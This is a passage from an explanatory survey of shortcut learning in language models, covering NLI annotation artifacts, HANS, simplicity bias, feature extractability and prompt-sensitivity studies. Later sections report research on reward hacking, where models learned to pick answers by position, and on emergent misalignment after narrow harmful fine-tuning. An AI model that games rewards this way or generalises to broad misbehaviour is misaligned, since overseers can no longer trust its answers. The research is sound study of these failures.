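# Shortcut learning in language models: why a model adapting to a task takes the easiest rule that fits

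## What a shortcut is and how a language model is adapted to a task

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model learns a rule its designers did not intend, which gives right answers on the available data but fails when the data change. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) with a small network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the shapes change position, it does no better than random guessing because it learned location instead of shape.

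Rules based on shape and location fit the training pictures equally well. So does a rule that counts white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. Geirhos and colleagues therefore sort decision rules by the data they work on. Some fail even on the training data, some work only on the training data, some also work on new data but only from the same source, and a few keep working when the source changes. Shortcuts belong to the third group, so an ordinary test set, which comes from the same source as the training set, cannot be used to distinguish them from the rule the designer intended.

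The intended feature is the property of the input that the designer wants the answer to depend on, here shape. A spurious cue is a property that correlates with the right answer in the given data but isn't what the task is about, here location. A conflict item is an input on which the two rules give different answers, such as a star in the top left corner. A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on the data at hand but fails when its cue and the intended feature indicate different answers.

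Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list three competing definitions (a feature that fails when the data shift, a feature with no causal link to the label, a feature that tiny perturbations can disrupt) and offer their own, based on pairs of inputs. For pairs that differ in the cue but agree in the intended feature, they compute how often the model gives both inputs the same answer, minus how often the true labels match. They do the same for pairs that agree in the cue but differ in the intended feature. The shortcut bias is the second figure minus the first, divided by two. A network that uses only location gets −1 and +1, so its bias is 1; a network that uses only shape gets 0 and 0. The definition behind this measure is very wide. Li and colleagues prove that any model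 with accuracy above zero but below 100% has some shortcut relative to the intended feature, so ordinary mistakes count too. The stricter definition above also requires the rule to score well on the data at hand.

### A shortcut at work in natural language inference

The best-documented case in language is natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. If the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" is true, the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" must also be true, so the correct label is entailment. The large datasets also use the labels contradiction and neutral.

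Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in two of those datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI (usually MNLI). Each worker saw a premise and wrote one sentence that was definitely true given it, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, suspected that people given these instructions fall into habits. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that looks only at single words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on the premise, and always choosing the most common label gives an accuracy of 34 to 35%. The classifier reached 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two MNLI test sets.

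Workers often wrote contradictions using words like "nobody", "no" and "never". They made neutral sentences by adding a purpose or a cause, so these tend to be long. For entailments, they replaced specific words with general ones ("animal" for "dog") or cut words out of the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses.

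A classifier that succeeds without the premise proves that a cue is available, but not that a model given both sentences uses it. Gururangan and colleagues partly tested this by splitting the test items into those their classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the first group in SNLI and 72.7% on the second. The gap is large, but 72.7% is still about double the baseline, and the second group may also be harder for other reasons.

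McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built the more direct test. They guessed at three rules a model might have learned from MNLI: that a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words, any unbroken stretch of its words, or any complete phrase in its grammatical structure. The guess was reasonable because MNLI's training set has 2,158 examples that support the word-overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a second crude rule based on negation. The test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), has 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates. The rule under test gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half, called conflict items, such as the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" with the hypothesis "The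 actor paid the judge".

BERT, then a state-of-the-art language model, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, it scored 95 to 99% on items where the rules give the right answer. On the conflict items, where chance is 50%, it scored 16% for word overlap, 4% for unbroken stretches and 16% for phrases. When the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object ("The senators mentioned the artist", "The artist mentioned the senators"), it got none right. HANS is somewhat hard for people too, with crowd workers averaging 76%. But they scored about the same on both halves, 75% and 77%, so these rules don't explain their errors.

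BERT was apparently able to do better. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, an increase of about 8%, the retrained model scored close to 100% throughout. But in another run, they left out the passive sentences whose hypothesis does follow and kept those whose hypothesis doesn't. BERT then scored 0% on the missing kind, which includes the judge and actor example. It had probably replaced the old shortcut with a new one, that a passive premise means no entailment.

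These are old models, but the datasets' cues still matter for recent ones. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from the test items and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each system kept. Systems that answer directly, from an older fine-tuned model to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, kept 36 to 72% on MNLI. They kept only 14 to 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers had to fool a strong model and so had less room to leave such cues. The same pattern appeared on 368 new items that no model could have seen, which is evidence against memorisation of MNLI as the explanation. All eight large models kept more on new items in MNLI's style than on those written to avoid its cues. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, was an exception on the two benchmarks, keeping 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but that is one model on 400 items per task.

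Replacing the crowd workers with a language model does not remove the problem either. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a BERT classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses alone scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on items written by GPT-4.

In their survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, Du, He and colleagues (2022) describe shortcuts besides word overlap and negation, including position (the answer always sits in the same sentence of the passage) and writing style. They trace shortcuts to skewed data, the pretrained model and the fine-tuning procedure. Most of the work they cover concerns fine-tuning, which is only one way to get a language model to do a task.

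### Three ways to adapt a model

A pretrained language model has learned to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text. The judge-and-actor pair looks different depending on how one adapts such a model to NLI. Two labels, entailment and non-entailment, are enough to show this, as in HANS.

Fine-tuning updates the model's weights on labelled examples, usually thousands of them or more. The model receives the two sentences with a separator between them:

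> The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge.

A small new layer, whose weights start out random, turns the model's internal representation of this input into one score per class. The label "entailment" is just a class number. The model doesn't output a word for it, and it receives no description of the task.

Prompt-based fine-tuning also updates the weights, but the new layer goes and a blank takes its place. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, developed one version and Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, another. In the format of Gao and colleagues the pair becomes:

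> The judge was paid by the actor? ____, The actor paid the judge.

The template is whatever surrounds the two sentences: the question mark, the blank and the comma. Each label gets a target word, the word the model must produce to stand for that class, here "Yes" for entailment and "No" for non-entailment. The probability of a label is then the probability the model gives its target word in the blank:

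$$p(\text{entailment} \mid \text{input}) = p(\text{blank} = \text{Yes} \mid \text{input in its template})$$

Training raises this probability for the correct label. The model already has weights for predicting "Yes", so it needs no new ones, which helps a great deal when examples are scarce. With 16 examples per class on SNLI, Gao and colleagues got 77.2% accuracy this way and 48.4% with standard fine-tuning.

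In-context learning changes no weights at all. The task arrives as text in the prompt, and the model continues the text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, made the method widely known. A prompt for the same pair might run:

> Decide whether the first sentence implies the second.
>
> First: The banker near the judge saw the actor. Second: The banker saw the actor. Implied? yes
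>
> First: The doctors visited the lawyer. Second: The lawyer visited the doctors. Implied? no
>
> First: The judge was paid by the actor. Second: The actor paid the judge. Implied?

The opening line is the instruction. Together with "First", "Second" and "Implied?", it makes up the template. The two middle lines are demonstrations, which are worked examples that each pair an input with its label. The target words are "yes" and "no", and the input-label mapping is the rule that connects inputs to labels. A prompt with several demonstrations is few-shot (Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100), and a prompt with only an instruction is zero-shot.

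Instruction tuning is a further round of fine-tuning on many tasks at once, each written as an instruction with the desired answer. It makes a model much better at doing a new task from an instruction alone, and the chat assistants now in public use have gone through it.

Brown and colleagues saw in-context learning partly as a way to avoid shortcuts. They argued that a model that never trains on a narrow dataset has less chance to learn that dataset's quirks, although it would still learn a correlation that runs throughout the pretraining text. Early evidence partly supported this. Du and colleagues report a comparison in which GPT-3, given a few demonstrations, did slightly worse than fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on ordinary test sets but better in most settings on harder ones, including HANS. But GPT-3 too did much better on the HANS items where the overlap rule is right than on the conflict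 items.

### What "least effort" means

A few examples are seldom enough to define a task. In an example from Schick and Schütze, one review praises a pizza, another says better sushi is available for half the price, and the two have different labels. A third review calls a pizza average and not worth the price. It should get the first review's label if the labels indicate the kind of food, but the second's if they indicate whether the text mentions prices. Both rules fit the labeled examples, so something else has to determine which one to use.

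Geirhos and colleagues borrow the phrase "Principle of Least Effort" from linguistics and conclude that networks always learn the easiest solution. Least effort here means that training, or a single pass through the prompt, reaches one rule more readily than another, not that the model tries to save effort. In fine-tuning, each update moves the weights in a direction that lowers the error. If a rule based on word overlap already removes nearly all the error, the remaining examples do little to move the weights towards a rule based on grammar. In-context learning doesn't update the weights, so the easy rule is whichever one the existing weights already apply to that kind of prompt.

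How easy a rule is also depends on the learner. According to Geirhos and colleagues, it varies with the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation method; a convolutional network could not have taken the star-and-moon shortcut, because its design makes location hard to use. The claim that models learn the easy rule is circular if "easy" just means "what the model learned". It is informative only if researchers measure ease separately, before training.

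### Three findings under one name

The word "shortcut" refers to at least three different findings in discussions of language models, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

HANS provides an example of a model using a spurious cue. After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails "The actor paid the judge", which is consistent with the overlap rule. The rule meets both parts of the strict definition because it scores well on MNLI and fails on conflict items.

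A model can ignore its instruction without taking a shortcut. If the prompt above opened with "Decide whether the two sentences rhyme" but kept the same demonstrations, and the model's answers stayed the same, the instruction was not affecting them. Similarly, Webson and Pavlick (2021) found that models learned as fast with many irrelevant or misleading instructions as with good ones. But this shows only that the model does not rely on the instruction. It may have inferred the real entailment relation from the examples, in which case it gets the conflict items right and is not taking a shortcut in the strict sense.

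The semantic prior is what the model already associates with a label word or a task from pretraining. Suppose the demonstrations flip the labels, so that every implied sentence gets "no" and the rest get "yes". A model that still answers "yes" for the judge and the actor is using the word's ordinary meaning instead of the mapping in the demonstrations. That rule fails the first half of the definition, because it gets all the flipped demonstrations wrong. With ordinary labels, it may be the intended rule. Such a prior would help explain why Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that random labels barely hurt performance.

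Priors can also hinder learning when the weights do change. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to label film reviews "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative, and it reached 92.7% accuracy. Swapping the two words lowered accuracy to 83.2%, so the model still learned most of the reversed mapping, but its accuracy varied more from one training sample to the next.

Each finding needs its own test. Reliance on a spurious cue is tested with items where the cue points to the wrong answer, insensitivity to instructions by changing the instruction, and reliance on a prior by flipping the labels. Webson and Pavlick's result is therefore no evidence that their models relied on word overlap. BERT received no instructions, so its failure on HANS doesn't show how models treat them.

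## Which feature fine-tuning picks when several fit the data

Logistic regression with only two weights shows how training can settle on one feature when another predicts the label just as well. The model multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results into a score and predicts +1 or −1 from the score's sign. Suppose the first feature is always 3y and the second is always y, where y is the label. Every example is then either (3, 1) with label +1 or (−3, −1) with label −1. Both features predict the label perfectly, and the only difference is that the first feature's values are three times the second's.

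Call the score times the label m. It is positive when the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence, and here it equals 3w₁ + w₂ for every example. Training minimises log(1 + e^(−m)), starting with both weights at zero. Each step of gradient descent, with step size η, adds

$$\Delta w_1 = 3\eta\,\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}, \qquad \Delta w_2 = \eta\,\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

Training always changes the first weight three times as much as the second, so at every point the weights equal (3c, c) for some number c. On a training example, the first feature contributes 9c to the score and the second contributes c, so the first supplies nine tenths of the total. On the conflict item (3, −1), the score is 9c − c = 8c, so the first feature determines the answer, as it also does on (−3, 1).

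The weaker feature's weight never catches up, because both updates contain the same factor, 1/(1 + e^m), which measures the remaining error. This factor starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.0067 when m reaches 5, at which point the weights are 1.5 and 0.5. If the second feature were the only one, its weight would have to reach 5 before the updates became that small. With both features present, the first removes most of the error while the second weight is still small. Further training raises both weights very slowly and keeps their ratio at 3 to 1.

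Conflict items in the training data would change this. Suppose a few examples are (−3, 1) with label +1, so that only the second feature is right. As the model relies more on the first feature, the error factor falls towards 0 on the ordinary examples and rises towards 1 on these few. These few then dominate the updates, and the model eventually relies on the second feature alone.

This illustrates the effect but proves nothing about transformers, the networks behind language models. A transformer computes its own features from the text and changes them as it trains, and real data rarely contain two perfect predictors. Nonlinear networks may also be more prone to shortcuts than linear models. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a feature's predictivity (how well it predicts the label) from its availability (how easily the model can extract it). Its theory implies that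 a network with one hidden layer of simple nonlinear units inevitably has a shortcut bias, while a linear model doesn't. Such a network can rely on a more available feature even when another is more predictive.

### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

In the worked case, one feature is easier because its values are larger. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) instead studied features that differ in the shape of the rule they require. They define a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy that feature allows. A linear feature needs one piece, with negative examples below it and positive ones above. A "5-slab" feature needs four, because its examples lie in five bands that alternate between the two classes.

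Shah and colleagues trained several kinds of network on data with one linear feature and many 5-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features the networks used, they randomised one group at a time. Randomising the linear feature reduced performance to chance, while randomising all the slab features changed neither the predictions nor the networks' confidence. This held even with 249 slab features. When the linear feature was removed from the data, the same networks reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the slab features.

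An image version gave the same result. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph, always a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could distinguish the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had to rely on the photograph.

In another experiment, Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with a linear feature that was right only 95% of the time and 7-slab features that were always right. The networks scored about 95% on test data and fell to chance when the linear feature was randomised. They scored 98% or more on the training data, so they had presumably memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning the better rule. Searching over training settings didn't help. This is a stronger preference for the simple feature than in the logistic regression above,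 which exceptions would eventually have moved off the first feature. But Shah and colleagues designed these datasets to have features of sharply different simplicity, and they hypothesise but did not show that real spurious cues are simple in this sense.

Gradient starvation is a proposed explanation for such results. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) developed the theory. In its example, a small network had to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could divide the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were moved slightly so that a straight line could barely divide them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and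 the usual forms of regularisation did not change this.

Their definition uses the strength of a feature in the training data, s, and the trained network's response to it, z*. Feature i starves feature j if strengthening i weakens the response to j:

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

Pezeshki and colleagues prove that when two features are coupled and one is stronger, the stronger one reduces how much the network learns of the other. The proof assumes two classes, two weakly coupled features, and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights. It defines a feature as a direction computed from the whole training set, so the theorem does not apply directly to the two input coordinates of the worked case. A similar effect does occur there, since changing the first feature from 3y to 10y reduces the second feature's share of the score from a tenth to about a hundredth.

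Spectral decoupling, a proposed remedy, penalises large outputs instead of large weights. In a two-group example, it held back the strong feature and let the weak one grow. It would not help in the worked case, where each example contains both features in the same proportion and every update keeps the 3:1 ratio. When the data don't distinguish two features, the outcome depends on how easily the model can already use each one.

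### Measuring how easily a model can read a feature

Pretraining makes some features of language much easier for a model to read than others, so "easy" has to mean more than fewer cuts or larger numbers. This makes BERT's failure on HANS puzzling, because other researchers had recovered who does what to whom from BERT's internal representations with over 90% accuracy. That information should have been enough to tell the judge from the actor, yet the fine-tuned model used word overlap.

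Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that two quantities together predict which feature a fine-tuned model uses. The first is extractability, how easily a feature can be read from the model's representations. They measure it by minimum description length (MDL), a method that Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had introduced for studying such representations. Imagine sending someone the labels for a set of sentences when they already have the sentences. You send a first block of labels in full, and both sides train a classifier on it. The classifier's predictions then help encode the second block, both sides retrain on the two blocks together, and so on. Apart from the first block, the cost in bits is

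$$\text{MDL} = -\sum_{i} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1 \mid \text{sentences in block } i+1)$$

where $p_i$ is the classifier trained on the first i blocks. If a feature is easy to read, the classifier predicts well after a few examples, and the remaining labels cost little. Ordinary accuracy can hide this difference. A classifier may end up detecting both the word "dog" and "dog" as the subject of "run" almost perfectly, but it needs more data for the second. The relative extractability of the intended feature is MDL(spurious) / MDL(intended), so a value above 1 means that the intended feature is easier.

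The second quantity is the share of training examples in which the spurious cue appears without the intended feature. These examples, called conflict items, are the evidence against the shortcut.

A first test trained a small network, without pretraining, on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious cue was the presence of the number 2 anywhere in the sequence. In one task, the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, which was slightly easier to extract than the cue (relative extractability about 1.26). The network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the cue. In another task, the intended feature was a match between the first and last numbers, which was much harder to extract than the cue (relative extractability 0.001). The network kept using the cue even when a large part of the data contradicted it.

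In the second test, models judged whether English sentences were grammatical. Lovering and colleagues built 20 pairs of features from three grammatical rules and several cues, including sentence length, tense and particular words. One rule is that "ever" needs a negative context, and the spurious cue paired with it is the presence of a negation word. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" contains a negation word and is grammatical. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" also contains one but is ungrammatical, because the negation is in the wrong place. Each training set started with 2,000 examples on which the rule and the cue agreed. The researchers then raised the share of examples on which they conflicted from 0 to 50% in steps, and recorded the lowest share at which the model classified almost perfectly.

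The easier the intended feature was relative to the cue, the fewer conflict items the model needed. The rank correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was clearly easier, the models used it even without conflict items. In most cases, the ratio of the two features' extractability predicted the outcome better than the extractability of either feature alone.

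This largely answers the worry that "models learn the easy rule" is circular, because Lovering and colleagues measured ease for each feature separately, before the two competed. But training their MDL classifiers updated all of the model's weights, so the measure partly reflects how fast fine-tuning learns a feature on its own, as well as what the representations contain beforehand. They also point out that their evidence is correlational. A causal test would make a feature easier to extract and then check whether the model uses it more.

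### More pretraining shifts the preference

The amount of pretraining could affect how easy a feature is to learn. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained 12 RoBERTa models on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion. They paired four linguistic features, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", with five surface features, such as whether the sentence contains "the". In each of the 20 resulting tasks, both features fitted every training example but gave different answers on the test items.

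Warstadt and colleagues first checked that each model could learn each feature when it was the only one available. Most could, even with little pretraining, but models pretrained on less than 100 million words did badly on two linguistic features. The researchers excluded the failures from the comparison and scored the remaining results from −1, when the model always follows the surface feature, to +1, when it always follows the linguistic one.

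Models could learn a linguistic feature without preferring it. When the training data was purely ambiguous, all models pretrained on up to 1 billion words clearly favoured surface features. Only RoBERTa-base consistently preferred linguistic features, though it still chose the surface feature much of the time. The model usually preferred the linguistic feature even when the word "the" separated the two classes perfectly.

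A few conflict items in the training data pushed the other models toward the linguistic feature, and models with more pretraining needed fewer. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the linguistic feature when conflict items made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the data. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million words never fully switched. For one pair of features, irregular past verbs against capitalised words, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 conflict items in 10,000 examples.

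The models used some cues much more readily than others. They relied heavily on capitalisation but little on sentence length, and often used the linguistic feature instead of length even without any conflict items.

RoBERTa-base differs from the other models in both the number of words it was pretrained on and the type of text, which also included news and web pages. This difference doesn't affect the trend among the models that Warstadt and colleagues trained themselves. Their findings fit with those of Lovering and colleagues. The initial check only shows that a model can learn a feature well enough to pass, while MDL measures how easily the model learns it. More pretraining may keep making linguistic features easier to learn long after a model can pass the check, although neither group tested this directly.

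### A strength for each of 37 features

If some features reliably beat others, it might be possible to rank them all on one scale. Researchers tried this in 2026 with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. Their basic design is a two-by-two grid that crosses two features. In one test, the features were the language of a passage (Spanish or English) and whether it was code or prose. They trained the model only on Spanish code, labeled X, and English prose, labeled Y. The other two combinations, Spanish prose and English code, were the conflict items, and the fine-tuned model sorted them by language.

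The 37 features range from surface details (capital letters, a planted word, "leetspeak" spellings that replace letters with numbers) to tone, structure, and content such as lying or harmful advice. The researchers trained on each of the 663 usable pairs twice, reversing the combination the second time (English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 contests. Claude models wrote most of the passages and checked that each had the right features.

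For each contest between features A and B, the researchers took the log-odds of the answer that A implies against the answer that B implies, and averaged them over the two conflict cells. They found that a single number per feature, its strength S, predicts this average fairly well:

$$D_{AB} \approx S_A - S_B$$

This works like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the expected result. Here the difference is the natural logarithm of the odds, measured in nats, so a lead of 5 nats means odds of about 150 to 1. Strengths estimated without a given pair predicted that pair's winner 92.4% of the time, with an R² of 0.74. The ranking was also nearly transitive. When A beat B and B beat C, A beat C in 98.4% of cases.

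The researchers also trained probes, simple linear classifiers that read the model's internal activations without changing its weights. For these the fit was better still, with 96.5% of winners right and an R² of 0.85. There is a simple reason to expect it. Let the vector **a** be the shift that feature A produces in the activations, and **b** the shift from feature B. In the training data the two always occur together, so the probe points roughly along **a** + **b**. A conflict item has A without B, which is **a** − **b**, and its score is

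$$(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b})\cdot(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}) = |\mathbf{a}|^2 - |\mathbf{b}|^2$$

Fine-tuning picks the feature with the larger shift, and each feature's strength is the square of its length. Lengths of 3 and 1 give strengths of 9 and 1, a difference of 8, as in the worked case at the start of this section.

Feature strengths measured by fine-tuning agreed only loosely with those from the usual probe, which averages activations over the whole passage (rank correlation 0.63). For example, a planted string of random characters barely changes a passage's average activation, but fine-tuning picks it up easily. Activations at the last position, where the model is about to answer, better predicted what fine-tuning would learn (0.85). Rankings from fine-tuning carried over well to four other models, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.92.

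Language and leetspeak, which affect the whole text, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and a writer's reference to itself as an AI were among the weakest. In one contest, the training data paired an emotional tone with lying and a flat tone with truth. The model sorted by tone, even when the researchers made the lies as blatant as possible. One flat-toned test passage attributed the tides to clockwork engines under the Atlantic, and the model gave it the same label as the flat, truthful passages from training. A classifier trained to catch lies could therefore learn almost any accidental difference between the honest and the dishonest examples instead. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tuning gave all four weak features more strength, harmfulness most of all, but they mostly stayed near the bottom.

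One number per feature doesn't fully explain which feature the model learns. The model learned mood when the researchers trained it to distinguish confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, but it learned confidence when they swapped the moods. They looked for a general explanation of such reversals and didn't find one. Results were also unstable when the features were nearly equal. In about 40% of those runs, the model learned neither feature and gave the same label to almost everything, and repeating a run sometimes changed which feature it learned.

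*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) also found that models trained on ambiguous data can learn quite different rules. The study trained transformers on tasks in which a simple rule and a structural one gave the same answers on all the training data. One group of 79 models learned to turn English statements into questions, where "move the first auxiliary verb" and "move the main clause's auxiliary verb" usually give the same result. All the models did well on ordinary test items but differed on items where the two rules disagreed. In a bracket-matching task, the models fell into clusters, and most consistently followed one rule instead of mixing the two.

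Conflict items also helped the weaker feature in the 2026 experiments, and their number mattered more than their share of the training data. In one variant, the researchers added one of the two missing cells in full, for example Spanish prose with the label for prose. The model then got the remaining cell right in 69% of cases. It usually failed when the gap in strength between the two features was more than about 12.7 nats, and most of the failures involved lying and similar features.

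An AI system carried out most of the experiments from human designs, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researcher who wrote up the results thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The researchers worry most about the generated passages, which got only spot checks, because any unnoticed difference between the two classes would itself be a spurious cue. They tested passage length, topic and paragraph layout, and none predicted the winners better than chance.

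### Naming a feature in the prompt

In the same experiments, the researchers tried naming the intended feature in the fine-tuning prompt, since the training data didn't show which one counted. For example, one instruction was to classify a passage by how many specific figures it contains and ignore everything else. Compared with a neutral prompt of the same form, the instruction moved the model towards the named feature in the large majority of the 1,326 combinations of pair and named feature. These included most of the combinations where the model had favoured the other feature, which are the cases that matter in practice. Naming some of the strongest features made the model rely on them less, perhaps because they had little left to gain. In the 27B model, naming worked well even when the feature was lying.

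The instruction barely improved the probes' results, even though the model read it before the passage. It seems to change which feature the model uses to answer, while leaving the representation of the passage largely unchanged. That fits the idea that fine-tuning selects among features the model already has.

Naming the spurious cue in training prompts can also reduce a model's reliance on it. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to judge the sentiment of reviews. Tags in the prompt named the topics each review mentioned, such as food or ambiance, and in the training data a topic correlated with the sentiment. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model lost much of its accuracy on test data with this correlation reversed. The researchers also tried telling the model to rely on the correlation in the training prompts but not in the test prompts, and the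 best such instruction recovered most of the loss.

A plausible explanation resembles the fading gradient in the worked case. When the prompt tells the model to use the cue, the model can follow that instruction, so less error remains to train it to use the cue in every context. A second paper with the same main title reports that adding one system prompt to all the training examples can limit other unwanted side effects of fine-tuning in a similar way. Both methods require someone to notice the cue first.

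### Ambiguity outside classification

The same thing happens when a model learns to write text. Tülu 3, an openly documented chat model, tends to add "I hope it is correct" when it answers two-part maths problems. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces this to fine-tuning examples in which such problems came with that phrase. When the researchers removed the phrase from the data, it never appeared in the answers, so it did not come from pretraining. When they varied how many of the examples had it, the model's rate of using it changed too. The model had learned how often to add the phrase, which is milder than the all-or-nothing reliance in Shah and colleagues' experiments, but the phrase has nothing to do with solving the problem.

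A model rewarded for correct answers can still learn a shortcut if the shortcut also produces correct answers. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct option in every multiple-choice training question was A. The reward was accurate for every question, but the models learned to choose answers by position. Further training on questions without this pattern reversed the habit, though unevenly.

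The easiest rule can also be broader than the training data require. After fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain, a model may behave badly in unrelated settings, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn to misbehave only in the narrow domain, but that the general solution reaches a lower training loss, even after adjusting for the size of the change to the weights, and is damaged less by small disturbances to the weights. A related post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, reports that when the researchers removed the extra penalty that had kept a model on the narrow solution and continued training, the model went back to the general one.

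Efficiency and stability measure how easy a rule is for the model, regardless of which solution ordinary fine-tuning reaches. Here they favour a rule that few people would call superficial. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to how people assemble such data. Selecting the examples ties a task to a trait, so the model can't learn one without the other. In this account, fine-tuning makes a whole persona more likely, and that persona then affects answers to any prompt. Harmful-looking examples selected for an educational purpose favour an educator's persona instead and do not lead to broad misalignment.

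The documents a model is trained on before fine-tuning can also determine which such general rule it learns. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, using synthetic documents about how the model should behave and why. In an example from Anthropic's research blog, two models had identical fine-tuning on conversations that expressed preferences for certain cheeses. One had first been trained on documents that attributed the preferences to a concern for affordable goods, and the other on documents that attributed them to a pro-American outlook. After fine-tuning, each model generalised to the value in its own documents.

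How far this works in practice is uncertain. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports on a related method, training on documents about aligned or misaligned AI. Training on the misaligned-AI documents made a model less aligned in situations close to those described, but the effect tended to disappear after later reasoning training. In more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on either kind of document scored about the same.

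## Instructions: what irrelevant and misleading prompts show

A person shown the sentences "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", and rewarded for correctly answering 0 or 1, would need many attempts to work out the task. If asked whether the second sentence must be true given the first, they could answer at once. Prompts also help language models. With a few dozen examples, prompt-based fine-tuning does much better than standard fine-tuning. By 2021, many researchers assumed this was because models, like people, understand prompts as instructions.

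In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested whether instructions help models because the models understand them. They reasoned that a person who understands an instruction does better with it than with a misleading instruction, irrelevant text or no instruction. If a model does equally well in all these cases, it can't be benefiting from understanding the instruction.

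### Five categories of template

The main task was RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment), a set of expert-written NLI pairs with two labels, entailment and non-entailment. Webson and Pavlick wrote over 30 templates in five categories, and finished writing them before the evaluation so that they couldn't pick favourable ones. Applied to the judge and the actor, one template from each category looks like this:

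| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructive | The judge was paid by the actor. Are we justified in saying that "The actor paid the judge"? |
| Moderately misleading | The judge was paid by the actor. Can that be paraphrased as: "The actor paid the judge"? |
| Extremely misleading | The judge was paid by the actor. Is the sentiment positive? The actor paid the judge. |
| Irrelevant | The judge was paid by the actor. Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "The actor paid the judge"? |
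| Null | The judge was paid by the actor. The actor paid the judge. |

Moderately misleading templates ask for a task related to NLI, and extremely misleading ones ask for an unrelated task. For this pair, the paraphrase question has the same answer as the entailment question, but in RTE the two answers usually differ. One of the researchers labelled 30 of the training examples by hand and found 17 entailments but only one paraphrase.

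The researchers also wrote 13 sets of target words, which gives more than 390 combinations of template and target words. When they compared templates, they always used "yes" for entailment and "no" for non-entailment.

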